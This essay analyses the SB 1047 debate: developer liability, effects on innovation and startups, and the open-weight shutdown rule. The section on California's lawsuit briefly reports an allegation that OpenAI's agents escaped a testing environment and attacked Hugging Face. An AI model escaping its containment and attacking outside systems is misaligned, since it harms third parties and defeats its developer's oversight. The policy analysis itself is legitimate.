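His remedy is also hard to apply to the harms in SB 1047. The laws he praised work because there is a person or company to sue or fine. If a terrorist group uses a model to plan an attack on a water system, the "application" is the attack, which is already a crime, and no regulator can set safety standards for it as one can for blenders. The developer may be the last law-abiding party who could have added a precaution.

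Legislators sometimes regulate an ingredient because people misuse it. Since 2006, American pharmacies have had to keep the decongestant pseudoephedrine behind the counter because people were making methamphetamine from it. Ng could reply that pseudoephedrine has one notorious misuse while a model has thousands, and nobody can design precautions for all of them. That seems fair, but it is a reason to limit a developer's duties to a few extreme harms, as SB 1047 did.

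### Motors, knives, cars, search engines and guns

Ng's motor was one of several comparisons in the debate. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife, which can be used to cut onions or to stab people, and said that governments shouldn't try to put an off-switch on it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Kelsey Piper of Vox contrasted carmakers, who are liable if a faulty car hurts someone, with the makers of search engines, who are not liable for what people do with the results. Lin's op-ed in the Los Angeles Times used the image of a gun in a child's hands.

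| Comparison | What carries the argument | How a frontier model differs |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | The maker sells a part and has no control over the finished product | A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse requests and cut off users |
| Kitchen knife | The user does the harm, and one knife can only do so much | The bill's harms start at mass casualties or $500 million |
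| Car | The maker designs the whole product and pays for defects | A model that helps a criminal may be working as designed |
| Search engine | It leads people to information that already exists | A model can write a plan, answer follow-up questions and carry out some of the steps |
| Gun in a child's hands | An adult gives a dangerous object to someone likely to misuse it | Most users are harmless, and the developer seldom knows which ones are not |

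The car comparison is of limited use to the bill's supporters. A carmaker pays when the brakes fail, but not when a driver runs someone over on purpose. The comparison would therefore fit a model that does damage nobody asked for. To extend it to misuse, a supporter would have to argue that weak safeguards are themselves a defect, like a car door that anyone can open without a key.

SB 1047 already treated models like search engines to some extent, because its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was easy to find elsewhere. Federal law also protects search engines from most lawsuits over what other people publish, but whether a model deserves the same protection for text it writes itself is a separate question.

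An adult who hands a loaded gun to a child is at fault even though the child pulls the trigger, mainly because the adult knows the danger. The comparison fits a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model can help someone make a bioweapon, but it fits poorly if the company tested carefully and found nothing. Comparing AI companies to gun makers is awkward for the bill's supporters, because a 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that people commit with their guns.

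Jeremy Nixon, who ran an AI startup, told TechCrunch that criminals, not labs, should answer for critical harm, and that probably all models had hazardous capabilities as the bill defined them. He was right if he meant that any model can be of some use to a criminal, but even the bill's February definition did not count help as minor as Ball's phishing email.

None of these comparisons settles who should pay, because how well each one fits depends on how much control the developer keeps over the model, what the developer knows, and how much the model adds to what a criminal could do anyway. The motor comparison, for example, fits much better once a developer has released a model's weights and can no longer refuse requests. A reasonable-care standard lets a court take such differences into account, while a rule that developers always pay or never pay does not.

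### Weil's case that the bill asked too little

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wanted developers to pay for harm caused by their models, even if they had been careful. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, written in May about a spring version of the bill, Weil (2024) approved of its precautions but doubted that they would be enough, because nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe.

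He argued that if a developer pays only when the attorney general can prove it fell short of the rules, it has a reason to satisfy the rules but little reason to go further. It's also very hard to prove that a safety plan was inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one at the time. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to look for a better plan.

Weil based this on the old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting. Strict liability applies if an activity is uncommon and carries a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Very few people train models with more than 10^26 operations, and Weil thought that a model that could cause over $500 million in damage, and that nobody knows how to make safe, clearly met the risk requirement. But the rule fits accidents better than misuse. It makes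 sense for a blasting company to pay for the windows it breaks, but it is less clear that the company should pay for the damage a thief does with its stolen dynamite.

Weil replied to the objection that this would inhibit innovation by arguing that a model with more social value than social cost should still be profitable. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, earns its developer $2 billion, and causes $3 billion in expected harm. Society is better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion and so won't build it.

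His argument was stronger for catastrophes too big for anyone to pay for. If a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Ordinary damages can't fix this, whether or not liability is strict.

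Weil proposed letting courts award punitive damages, based on the size of the risk, after a smaller accident that showed a catastrophe had been likely. He also suggested requiring developers of dangerous models to buy insurance, so they would have to persuade an insurer before release that the model was safe enough to cover. He thought it odd to tie penalties to the cost of training, since an expensive model isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

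The legislature mostly decided against Weil's approach. The final bill kept penalties tied to training costs, dropped most penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, and required no insurance, although it allowed punitive damages. Weil also disagreed with the bill's most prominent supporters, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell, who had considered the absence of strict liability a point in its favour.

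### A worked example

Suppose that in 2026 someone subscribes to a covered model, gets precise instructions for attacking part of California's power grid that were not available anywhere else, and follows them. The attack destroys $500 million of a utility's equipment, and businesses without power lose another $100 million in income. Nobody is hurt, and the attacker has no money. Excluding wages, the developer had spent $250 million on the model, including $200 million on computing power.

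Under existing negligence law, the utility could sue the developer, but it would have to show that the developer was careless and that an attack like this was foreseeable. If it won, it could recover up to the full $500 million, because in California each party at fault for an economic loss can owe all of it, no matter how much others are also at fault. If the utility's own security had been poor, it would get less. The businesses would probably get nothing, because in 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not sue the gas company in negligence for lost income alone.

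Under the bill's February text, whether a developer was at fault would have depended largely on whether it had certified the model. A developer whose certificate was reasonable but wrong would have broken no rule, which was one of Weil's complaints. A certificate would have been unreasonable if it did not account for a risk that the federal AI Safety Institute, or another developer of a comparable model, had identified. The other developer did not need to have published its finding, so a company could have been at fault for missing a risk it had no way to know about. A developer without a certificate would have had to follow all official guidance and industry best practices, and could have been penalized for missing one item even if it was careful overall.

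Under the final text, the case would again depend mainly on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could ask for damages as well as a penalty, but the text did not specify whose losses the damages would cover, so a court would have had to decide whether to include the businesses' losses.

| | Existing negligence law | February text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Owes the damage and faces prison | Same | Same |
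| Careful developer | Owes nothing | Owes nothing if it reasonably certified the model; otherwise could face a penalty for missing an item of guidance | Probably owes nothing |
| Careless developer | Up to $500 million to the utility | Same, plus a state suit for victims' damages and a penalty of up to $25 million | Same, plus a state suit for damages, possibly punitive, and a penalty of up to $20 million |
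| Officer who signs for the company | Has nothing to sign | Commits perjury if the officer knows the certificate is false | Faces civil liability for lying to the state |

The penalties are for a first violation, and no victim could collect twice for the same loss. The maximum under the final text is about 3 percent of the $600 million in damage, so a developer would have had much more to fear from being sued for damages, a risk it already faced without the bill. This supports Brookings' description of the bill as mostly a clarification of existing duties.

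The bill's bigger effect would have been on what the utility could prove. The utility's lawyers could have used the test records, published protocol and yearly audits the bill required to compare what the developer did with what it had promised. Even a developer that expected to be careful might reasonably dislike this part of the bill.

### Suing OpenAI without SB 1047

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 without these tools. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleged that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and had missed or ignored signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it would be hard for the company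 to claim that the attack was unexpected.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although the case resembles a negligence claim. Boone reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Neither law requires $500 million in damage or a model above a certain size, which strengthens Ball's point about existing law.

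The suit is not much of a guide to misuse, however, because it involves no criminal user. OpenAI can't argue that someone else was to blame for what happened to Hugging Face.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safeguards and secure testing were misleading. His case would have been weaker without them. SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to publish a safety protocol, and would have banned false statements about it.

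Bonta has also had trouble getting information. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Under SB 1047, Bonta could have asked for the full protocol and the auditor's report without suing.

Florida's attorney general brought a broader set of claims on June 1, 2026, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is about ChatGPT, a product the public already uses, so it comes closer to Newton's question than California's case does. If the strict liability claim succeeds, OpenAI could owe damages in Florida without proof that it was careless, which is more than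 SB 1047 would have allowed in California.

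## Would the bill have harmed startups and innovation?

Legal duties cost a company money even if nobody sues it, because it has to pay for tests, records and lawyers. Opponents of SB 1047 said these costs would reduce innovation in California. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator in warning that vague wording could "kill California tech".

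### What "innovation" meant

Opponents of the bill used "innovation" to mean different things. In *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* (2024), the Center for American Entrepreneurship mostly meant new companies, which it credited with a disproportionate share of innovations and nearly all net new jobs. In his newsletter piece *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng meant basic AI research, which he wanted anyone to be able to do and share. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, worried about California's economy and the state's 1.5 million tech workers. Other opponents meant America's lead over China.

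Losing developers to other states is a different harm from losing the US lead over China. If a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the US lead over China stays the same.

Opponents often shifted from one meaning to another within a sentence. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, wrote that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's position as the global leader in technology. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and concluded that "given those risks" federal policy should protect "America's AI edge". But their leaving California would threaten that edge only if they also left the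 country. OpenAI also argued in its letter that a federal framework would help the US stay ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. That argument doesn't depend on anyone leaving California.

Some supporters also changed the meaning of "innovation". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, promised "ethical innovation". If that means innovation that follows safety rules, a safety bill produces more of it by definition, and readers still don't know whether the bill would reduce innovation in the ordinary sense.

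### The Los Angeles Times op-eds

On August 8, 2024, the Los Angeles Times ran two op-eds, one for the bill and one against it. Simon Last, who wrote in support, co-founded Notion, a San Francisco company that makes software for notes and documents. Paul Lekas, who wrote against it, headed public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group in Washington. Both assessed the July 3 version of the bill.

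Last wrote that the bill would affect only companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train. Startups build their products on those models, so they would benefit from the safety testing without having to do it. He called the idea that companies would leave California "nonsensical", because the state had the talent and the capital, and because the bill applied to developers doing business there wherever they were based.

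He was mostly right about who had to comply, but he made enforcement sound milder than it was. He mentioned lawsuits only for mass casualties or $500 million in damage, whereas the July 3 text also allowed penalties for violations that harmed nobody.

Lekas argued that the bill would require developers to anticipate and prevent every possible misuse of their models, which would be impossible, especially without agreed standards for measuring the risk. So developers would keep useful products from Californians, or weigh the cost of complying against "the value of doing business elsewhere". Lekas warned that California could lose its edge, and that foreign developers who didn't have to follow such rules would gain.

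The July text didn't require the impossible, because its "reasonable assurance" standard demanded less than certainty. Lekas had a stronger point about the missing standards, and his mention of criminal liability was accurate on August 8, a week before Wiener agreed to drop the perjury clause.

Most of his argument also holds if compliance is merely expensive. He claims the cost would make developers more cautious or drive them away, and California, or the whole country, would then fall behind. Any one of these steps could fail to happen.

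### Who would have had to comply

The table applies the bill's coverage rule to four cases. The money in the second and fourth is for computing power, at market prices.

| Case | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds an app on another company's model | No developer duties | No developer duties |
| Firm that spends $2 million fine-tuning a covered model | None at 2024 prices, but possible later | No developer duties |
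| University lab | None unless it trains a model above both thresholds | Same |
| Developer that spends $150 million and uses 2 × 10^26 operations | All of them | All of them |

The startup has no duties because it is not a "developer," which the California Legislature defined as whoever trains a covered model or fine-tunes one past the threshold. Even if the startup combines the model with its own software, the duty to prevent critical harm stays with the company that trained the model.

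A firm that spent $2 million on fine-tuning would have been well below the July threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 2 × 10^26 operations cost $150 million, $2 million buys about 2.7 × 10^24, roughly an eleventh of the threshold. But the threshold had no minimum cost, and the price of computing power was falling. If the price fell elevenfold, the same $2 million would have made the firm a developer under the bill, unless the state had raised the threshold, which it could do from 2027. Small firms therefore had a modest reason to worry when Last and Lekas wrote, but the $10 million minimum added in August removed it.

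The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all university labs. A private university such as Stanford would have had the same duties as a company if it trained a model above the threshold. A public university such as Berkeley might have been exempt even then, because the bill applied to "persons" and its definition of the word mentions only nongovernmental organisations. Academics were more worried about losing access to open models that companies publish.

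The fourth developer is over both limits, so it would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements, including a safety protocol, testing and yearly audits. Its first penalty could have reached $15 million. If it had used only 9 × 10^25 operations, or paid only $90 million, the bill would not have covered it.

Such a developer might well call itself a startup. Baselight's *Forbes AI50–2024*, a copy of the magazine's list of promising AI startups, includes Anthropic, which had raised $7.7 billion. The supporters' fact sheet *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* therefore said only that "the vast majority" of AI startups would have little or no new duties. thezvi noted another exception, which Last left out. A young cloud company that rented out a very large cluster, with tens of thousands of the best chips of 2024, would have had to check who its biggest customers were even if it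 never trained a model.

### Costs passed on to small firms

Opponents replied that small firms would be hurt indirectly, through the models they depend on. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in June of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). An *Open Letter* asking for a veto, with 228 signatures, used the same phrase.

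One indirect cost would be higher prices. NetChoice compared liability to a tax on creating things. Lekas did not estimate the cost, but suppose complying cost the fourth developer $5 million. That would add about 3 percent to its $150 million, and it could spread the increase over all its customers. Damages could be a much bigger expense, but developers already faced those under negligence law.

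The July text also required developers that sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and it banned unlawful discrimination in prices or access. These rules would have helped a startup that bought access from a competitor. The legislature later removed them, so in this respect the final bill was worse for startups than the one Last had defended.

NetChoice also wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that could be shut down "at the whims of a regulator". Under the July text, only a court could order a shutdown, and only after harm or an imminent threat. Companies regularly retire old models, so a startup that relies on one supplier risks losing access to its model with or without SB 1047.

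A more realistic worry is that a nervous developer would delay a model or not offer it in California. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, out of the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. The bill was meant to hold back dangerous models, but it would have harmed innovation if companies also held back safe ones because they couldn't tell how a court would read "unreasonable risk". It's hard to say how many safe models would have been held back, but I wouldn't assume there would have been none.

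Founders disagreed about the bill. Notion (2024) sent the governor a letter of support on August 16, writing as a company that builds products around other firms' models. But it had over 100 million users, so it was not a typical startup. Many more founders had signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill, and they presumably understood their own businesses well.

### Would developers have left?

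Gandhi disputed the threats to leave in a CalMatters guest commentary, *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, which the Santa Monica Daily Press also ran as *California must not fall for tech industry's false choices on AI safety*. He argued that Google and Meta were fighting a bill that would hold them to the grand promises they had already made about AI safety. He thought the threats "ring hollow" because a startup has a much better chance of huge success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country.

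If the companies were already doing most of what the bill required, complying would have cost them little extra. According to Goldman, Dan Hendrycks told Bloomberg that most companies were already testing for safety under President Biden's executive order, and that the bill would keep this going if a later president rescinded the order. President Trump did so in January 2025. But a law would still cost companies more than a promise, which they can quietly drop when it becomes inconvenient.

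Good evidence supports Gandhi's other point. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) reported that California had 15.7 percent of American AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8 percent in Texas. More than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups that year went to the Bay Area. A region with this much of the industry is hard for companies to leave, but the figures don't show how strict a law would have to be before they left.

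Leaving California would not have helped them much. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention location, so a company in Texas would have had the same duties unless it gave up its Californian customers. This also weakens Lekas's claim about foreign developers, although California would have struggled to collect a penalty from a foreign lab with no staff or property in the state.

Gandhi was less fair to his opponents. He wrote that they thought "any regulation" would drive innovation out, but Lekas wanted guardrails and praised state laws on deepfakes. Gandhi also rejected the choice between innovation and safety, but then presented his own choice between a future where everyone shares AI's benefits and one where its harms fall on young people and vulnerable groups. He cited a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported the bill's core provisions. That support is a reason for a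 politician to sign the bill, but it doesn't show whether the bill would harm startups or innovation.

### What a disaster would do to the industry

Even if no developer left, extra caution might have slowed American companies while Chinese ones caught up. The bill set no waiting period and required no government approval, so any delay would have depended mostly on how long testing took.

In *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, an op-ed that TIME published in the week of the Assembly vote, Hendrycks argued that a disaster could set the industry back much further than the bill would. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Regulators overhauled the safety rules, plants became more expensive to run, and nuclear power stopped expanding for 30 years. He also pointed to social media. In 2010, 67 percent of American adults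 who used it thought its effect was mostly positive, but by the time he wrote, 64 percent of Americans saw it negatively.

The nuclear example also supports Lekas's fear of expensive regulation, since Hendrycks himself says such regulation stopped nuclear power. Hendrycks's argument depends on modest rules now making harsh rules later less likely, but he admitted that stricter rules might not have prevented the accident. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors for years before 1979. Social media is a worse example, because its companies lost the public's trust and still made enormous profits.

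He was right, though, that not passing the bill also has costs. Suppose a disaster would cost the industry $100 billion. Rules that cost $100 million a year would then pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody knew whether SB 1047 would do that, but Lekas's op-ed left out this possible benefit.

### "32 of the top 50"

Last and Newsom cited the same statistic but reached opposite conclusions about the bill. Last wrote that 32 of the Forbes top 50 AI companies were in California, so the state had a responsibility to help the industry flourish and should pass the bill. Near the start of his veto message, Newsom wrote that California had 32 of "the world's 50 leading" AI companies, and he later warned that the bill might curtail innovation. Fortune (2024) called the 50 companies the "largest" in its report on the veto.

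The Forbes list covers only privately held startups, as HealthManagement's *Forbes AI 50* explains, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Nvidia. Notion joined it in 2024, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI 50*. The list therefore included companies that would have had no duties under the bill and missed some of those most likely to have them. California's share of the list does show that the state had a lot to lose if AI startups left, as Last and Newsom agreed, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the bill would have made them leave.

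The figure isn't much use for tracking departures either. In June 2024 the California Governor's Office (2024) was still using 35, the number on the 2023 list according to Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023). A law that never took effect can't have caused the fall from 35 to 32. The California Governor's Office (2025) gave 33 in December 2025, and AIxploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026) also counted 33 on the 2026 list, where 20 of the 50 companies were new. With that much turnover, the total can stay the same while individual companies come and go.

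Critics predicted departures again when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, StateScoop reported. The later counts show no exodus, which is some evidence against that prediction. But SB 53 is a weak test of what SB 1047 would have done. The Hill described SB 1047 as much stricter. SB 53's more detailed disclosure rules apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025), and the law had been in force only a few months when Forbes published its 2026 list.

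Headquarters counts can also fail to show where the work happens. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, yet in December 2025 the governor's office still boasted that Elon Musk had his global research and development headquarters in the Bay Area. Conversely, a developer that disliked SB 1047 could have kept its San Francisco headquarters and hired new engineers elsewhere.

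## The dispute over open-source models and the shutdown rule

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify. The op-eds usually called such models "open source", although developers often don't release the training data. The best-known examples in 2024 were Meta's Llama models. Llama 3 came out in April, and Meta told the Los Angeles Times that people had downloaded it 20 million times by mid-August.

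Open-source models are a hard case for a safety law because the developer loses control of them once it releases them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a dangerous request, ban the user, fix a weakness it discovers later, or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer. It also can't see how people use their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards with a little extra training. If the developer learns a year later that the model helps with bioweapons, it can take down the download page but can't recall the existing copies.

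Open models also have benefits that closed ones lack. The California State Assembly's June committee analysis pointed out that independent experts can examine an open model's inner workings. Students can take the model apart, and a small company can adapt it cheaply. The committee added that the same openness makes it easier to alter a model to produce deepfake pornography or propaganda.

### Li's op-ed, claim by claim

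In a Fortune op-ed published on August 6, Fei-Fei Li (2024) called the bill well-meaning but expected it to hurt the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the tech giants. She was judging the July 3 version of the bill.

Li first argued that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable along with the person responsible. No developer can predict every use, she wrote, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs". But under the July text, developers were liable for misuse only if they had broken one of the bill's duties, and the safety duties concerned only critical harms. Budding coders would also not have reached the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs. Li's concern was better founded for people who fine-tune existing models. The threshold for them had no minimum cost yet, and the state could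 have raised or lowered it from 2027, as the law firm Orrick (2024) noted in July.

Li also wrote that the shutdown requirement would force every model over a certain threshold to include a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. She thought this would "devastate the open-source community", which she credited with innovations ranging from GPS to the internet.

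This was wrong about the bill's text at the time. The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a covered model's training, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative. So the developer had to be able to turn off the copies it controlled, but not a copy on a student's computer, and it did not have to build a shutdown mechanism into the download. The committee had explained this seven weeks before Li's op-ed, writing that open-source users could "rest easy".

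Li's case would have been much stronger a few months earlier. The June 5 version of the bill still defined a shutdown as stopping all copies on computers that the developer or the operator of a computing cluster possessed or controlled, which could include a startup's downloaded copy on a rented server. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that this version made an exception for models under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which roughly described an open licence that anyone can accept without asking. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret, and the committee replaced it with the simpler rule about control.

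Even the July text was unclear in places. The second item in its shutdown definition was only "a covered model", and the legislature later added "controlled by a developer" to remove any doubt. The summer text also let a court order the deletion of a model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat, which may be where Li got the idea of deletion. Such an order would have bound the developer that broke the law, so it could have ended new downloads from the developer's site but wouldn't have erased anyone else's copy.

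The op-eds overlooked the one shutdown requirement that could have stopped a downloaded model. The bill required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the computers their biggest customers were using. The June version covered only computers on which a customer was training a covered model. The final version, which appears in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), also covered computers on which the customer operated models. But it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and cloud companies can already cut off customers who break their terms.

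### Would academic research have suffered?

Li also wrote that the bill would be "a death knell to academic AI", because students learn by studying open-weight models and a kill switch would discourage them. The kill-switch part of this argument fails for the reason already given, and the rest depends on whether companies would keep publishing models for students to study.

Universities would have kept the models they already had. The largest Llama model, which Meta released two weeks before the op-ed, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by Meta's figures, or under 40 percent of the bill's threshold. The danger was that future models would cross the threshold and companies would then keep them closed. This would hurt universities that depend on free models more than companies that can afford to buy access. Bought access is also no substitute for some research, such as studying how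 a model stores a fact, which requires the model's parameters.

Li admitted that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that universities would fall under the bill if governments gave them much more money for AI. That is true, but a model that costs over $100 million is no safer because a university trained it. She also called for more public investment but didn't mention CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, though it was still unfunded.

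Her last complaint, that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, was accurate. She then described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. The July text required both, so it covered fewer models than her readers would have thought.

### Three replies

Li's op-ed raised two worries about open models. The first was that the law would let someone disable or delete models people had already downloaded. This is the weaker objection, because the bill's text ruled it out almost entirely. The stronger one is that developers who stay liable for other people's modified versions may stop releasing models. Li only hinted at this when she wrote that developers would "pull back and act defensively".

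Yoshua Bengio answered Li in Fortune with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Fortune dates the article August 15, almost two weeks earlier than Senator Wiener's office does. Bengio was still hoping for "additional key amendments", so he was probably judging the same July text as Li.

Bengio pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. Legislators had written this exception so that open-source developers could comply, and it settles the worry about deletion. He also wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in all circumstances. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but Bengio wrote that "we can never go back".

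SB 1047 would not have covered that case, because the abuse doesn't meet the bill's definition of critical harm. But the example shows that terms of use don't prevent misuse once a model is public. Bengio conceded that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, complying with the bill would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought a democratic process should decide how much risk was acceptable, since otherwise the most reckless company would decide for everyone.

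Bengio more or less accepted that some models would stay closed, and he defended that outcome. His position is coherent, but it doesn't address how many harmless models would also stay closed. He was less consistent about oversight, writing that companies must not "grade their own homework" shortly after praising the bill for relying on their self-assessments. Under the July text, outside audits would not have begun until 2028.

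Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had sold an AI startup to Uber, wrote Li an open letter. He said that the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use and that, as he understood the latest version, the kill switch did not apply to open models outside the developer's control. He added that companies able to spend $100 million on one training run were "not exactly 'little-tech'". He also complained that Li said she favoured regulation but proposed nothing specific against mass casualties or large cyberattacks. That criticism was fair, since her op-ed offered only general principles and an invitation to work together.

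His letter is the most direct correction of her op-ed, but it leaves out any responsibility a developer might have for a modified copy of its model. He wrote that developers only had to put "reasonable safeguards" in place, which made the bill sound less strict than it was, because the July text also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Lawrence Lessig came closest to addressing the worry about liability in The Nation on August 30, when the final text was available. His article, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), mainly answered members of Congress who had written to Senator Wiener claiming that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone misused its technology downstream. Lessig replied "Wrong", because misuse alone created no liability. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable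 risks of critical harm, and Lessig asked which other industry may sell products without that duty.

He added that open-source programmers have long used licences to disclaim liability for economic losses, and he thought this might well make sense for ordinary economic losses. But a licence doesn't override the rest of tort law, under which injured people sue, and he saw no good reason to exempt software developers from it when the harm is mass casualties. SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability for violating the bill, so a disclaimer in an open licence would not have protected the developer from the attorney general.

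Lessig compared the bill's shutdown rule to a regulation requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids, which nobody thinks ruins the companies that make electrical products. He argued that a shutdown capability would make an open model more attractive to businesses, because a runaway model could get them sued. But he had just explained that the rule didn't cover copies outside the developer's control. A business running its own downloaded copy would therefore get no shutdown capability from the developer, and any benefit would go mainly to customers of models that the developer runs itself.

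Lessig also claimed that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models, but it banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He could easily have defended that ban, but he shouldn't have denied that it existed.

### Why a developer might stop releasing models

The strong form of the objection goes like this:

1. Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its safeguards.
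2. The original developer stays responsible for the modified copy, unless someone has fine-tuned it a great deal.
3. The developer can't watch or repair that copy.
4. So releasing a model openly carries a legal risk that selling access to it does not.
5. So some developers will keep their largest models closed.

Premises 1 and 3 are true. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after all the fine-tuning for which the bill held the developer responsible. Premise 2 needs more care because only some of the bill's duties were limited to copies the developer controlled. The table compares the duties, using the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

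| Duty | Model that the developer runs itself | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Must be able to turn it off | Must be able to turn off only its own copies |
| Protection against theft and unsafe changes | Covers the model and the developer's copies | Does not cover other people's copies |
| Incident reports | Covers the model and the developer's copies | Does not cover incidents that affect only other people's copies |
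| Testing | Must consider how people could modify the model | Same, but people can modify anything |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care; can add or repair them later | Reasonable care, including for modified copies; can't repair copies already out |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Can withdraw the model if new dangers appear | Has to get the decision right the first time |

Opponents often objected to the duties in the top half of the table, where the bill made allowances for open models. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected to a "requirement to prevent downstream modifications", but the only copies this duty covered were those the developer controlled. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected to a shutdown rule for models of 10^26 operations "or similar performance", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves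 to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The legislature had dropped the "similar performance" criterion by early June.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, made a similar mistake in September, after the final text had reached Newsom. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said that companies releasing open code would find it "essentially impossible" to track changes to it and ensure that an off switch works. He was right that this is impossible, but the bill didn't require it. He acknowledged that amendments had reduced the harm to open source, but still expected compliance to be a significant burden.

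The bottom half of the table supports him on that. The bill required developers to describe how their tests dealt with modifications, and its definition of a modification included "removing safeguards". In practice, a company planning an open release would probably have had to remove the safeguards from its own model and test how dangerous it was without them.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching project fast.ai, criticised the bill on more technical grounds. He wanted lawmakers to distinguish between releasing a model and deploying it. A set of weights is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it in a working system, and the person who publishes the file can't make it safe in every system others might build. In his view, a law that makes safety a condition of release therefore comes close to banning open release, while a law about deployment would leave researchers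 free to share models. His argument resembles Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications and has the same gap, since a terrorist group that runs a downloaded model in private will not follow a law on deployment.

Suppose a developer publishes a covered model, a stranger spends $50,000 removing its safeguards, and a terrorist group uses the result to attack a water system. If the developer had tested the model without its safeguards and found that it added little to what attackers could already do, it would have a good defence. If it had tested the model only with the safeguards on, it probably would not. If its tests had shown that the model was dangerous without them, it could hardly have released the weights, although it might still have sold access. In that case the strong form is right that the model would stay closed, but the bill's supporters wanted that outcome.

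Cases where the tests are inconclusive are harder. A company that sells access to a model can start with a few customers, watch what they do and tighten the safeguards, which it can't do with weights it has already published. The bill's factors for judging reasonable care, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol, were "relevant but not conclusive", so even an exemplary developer had no guarantee of meeting the standard. A cautious lawyer would advise against publishing, and the public would lose some safe models.

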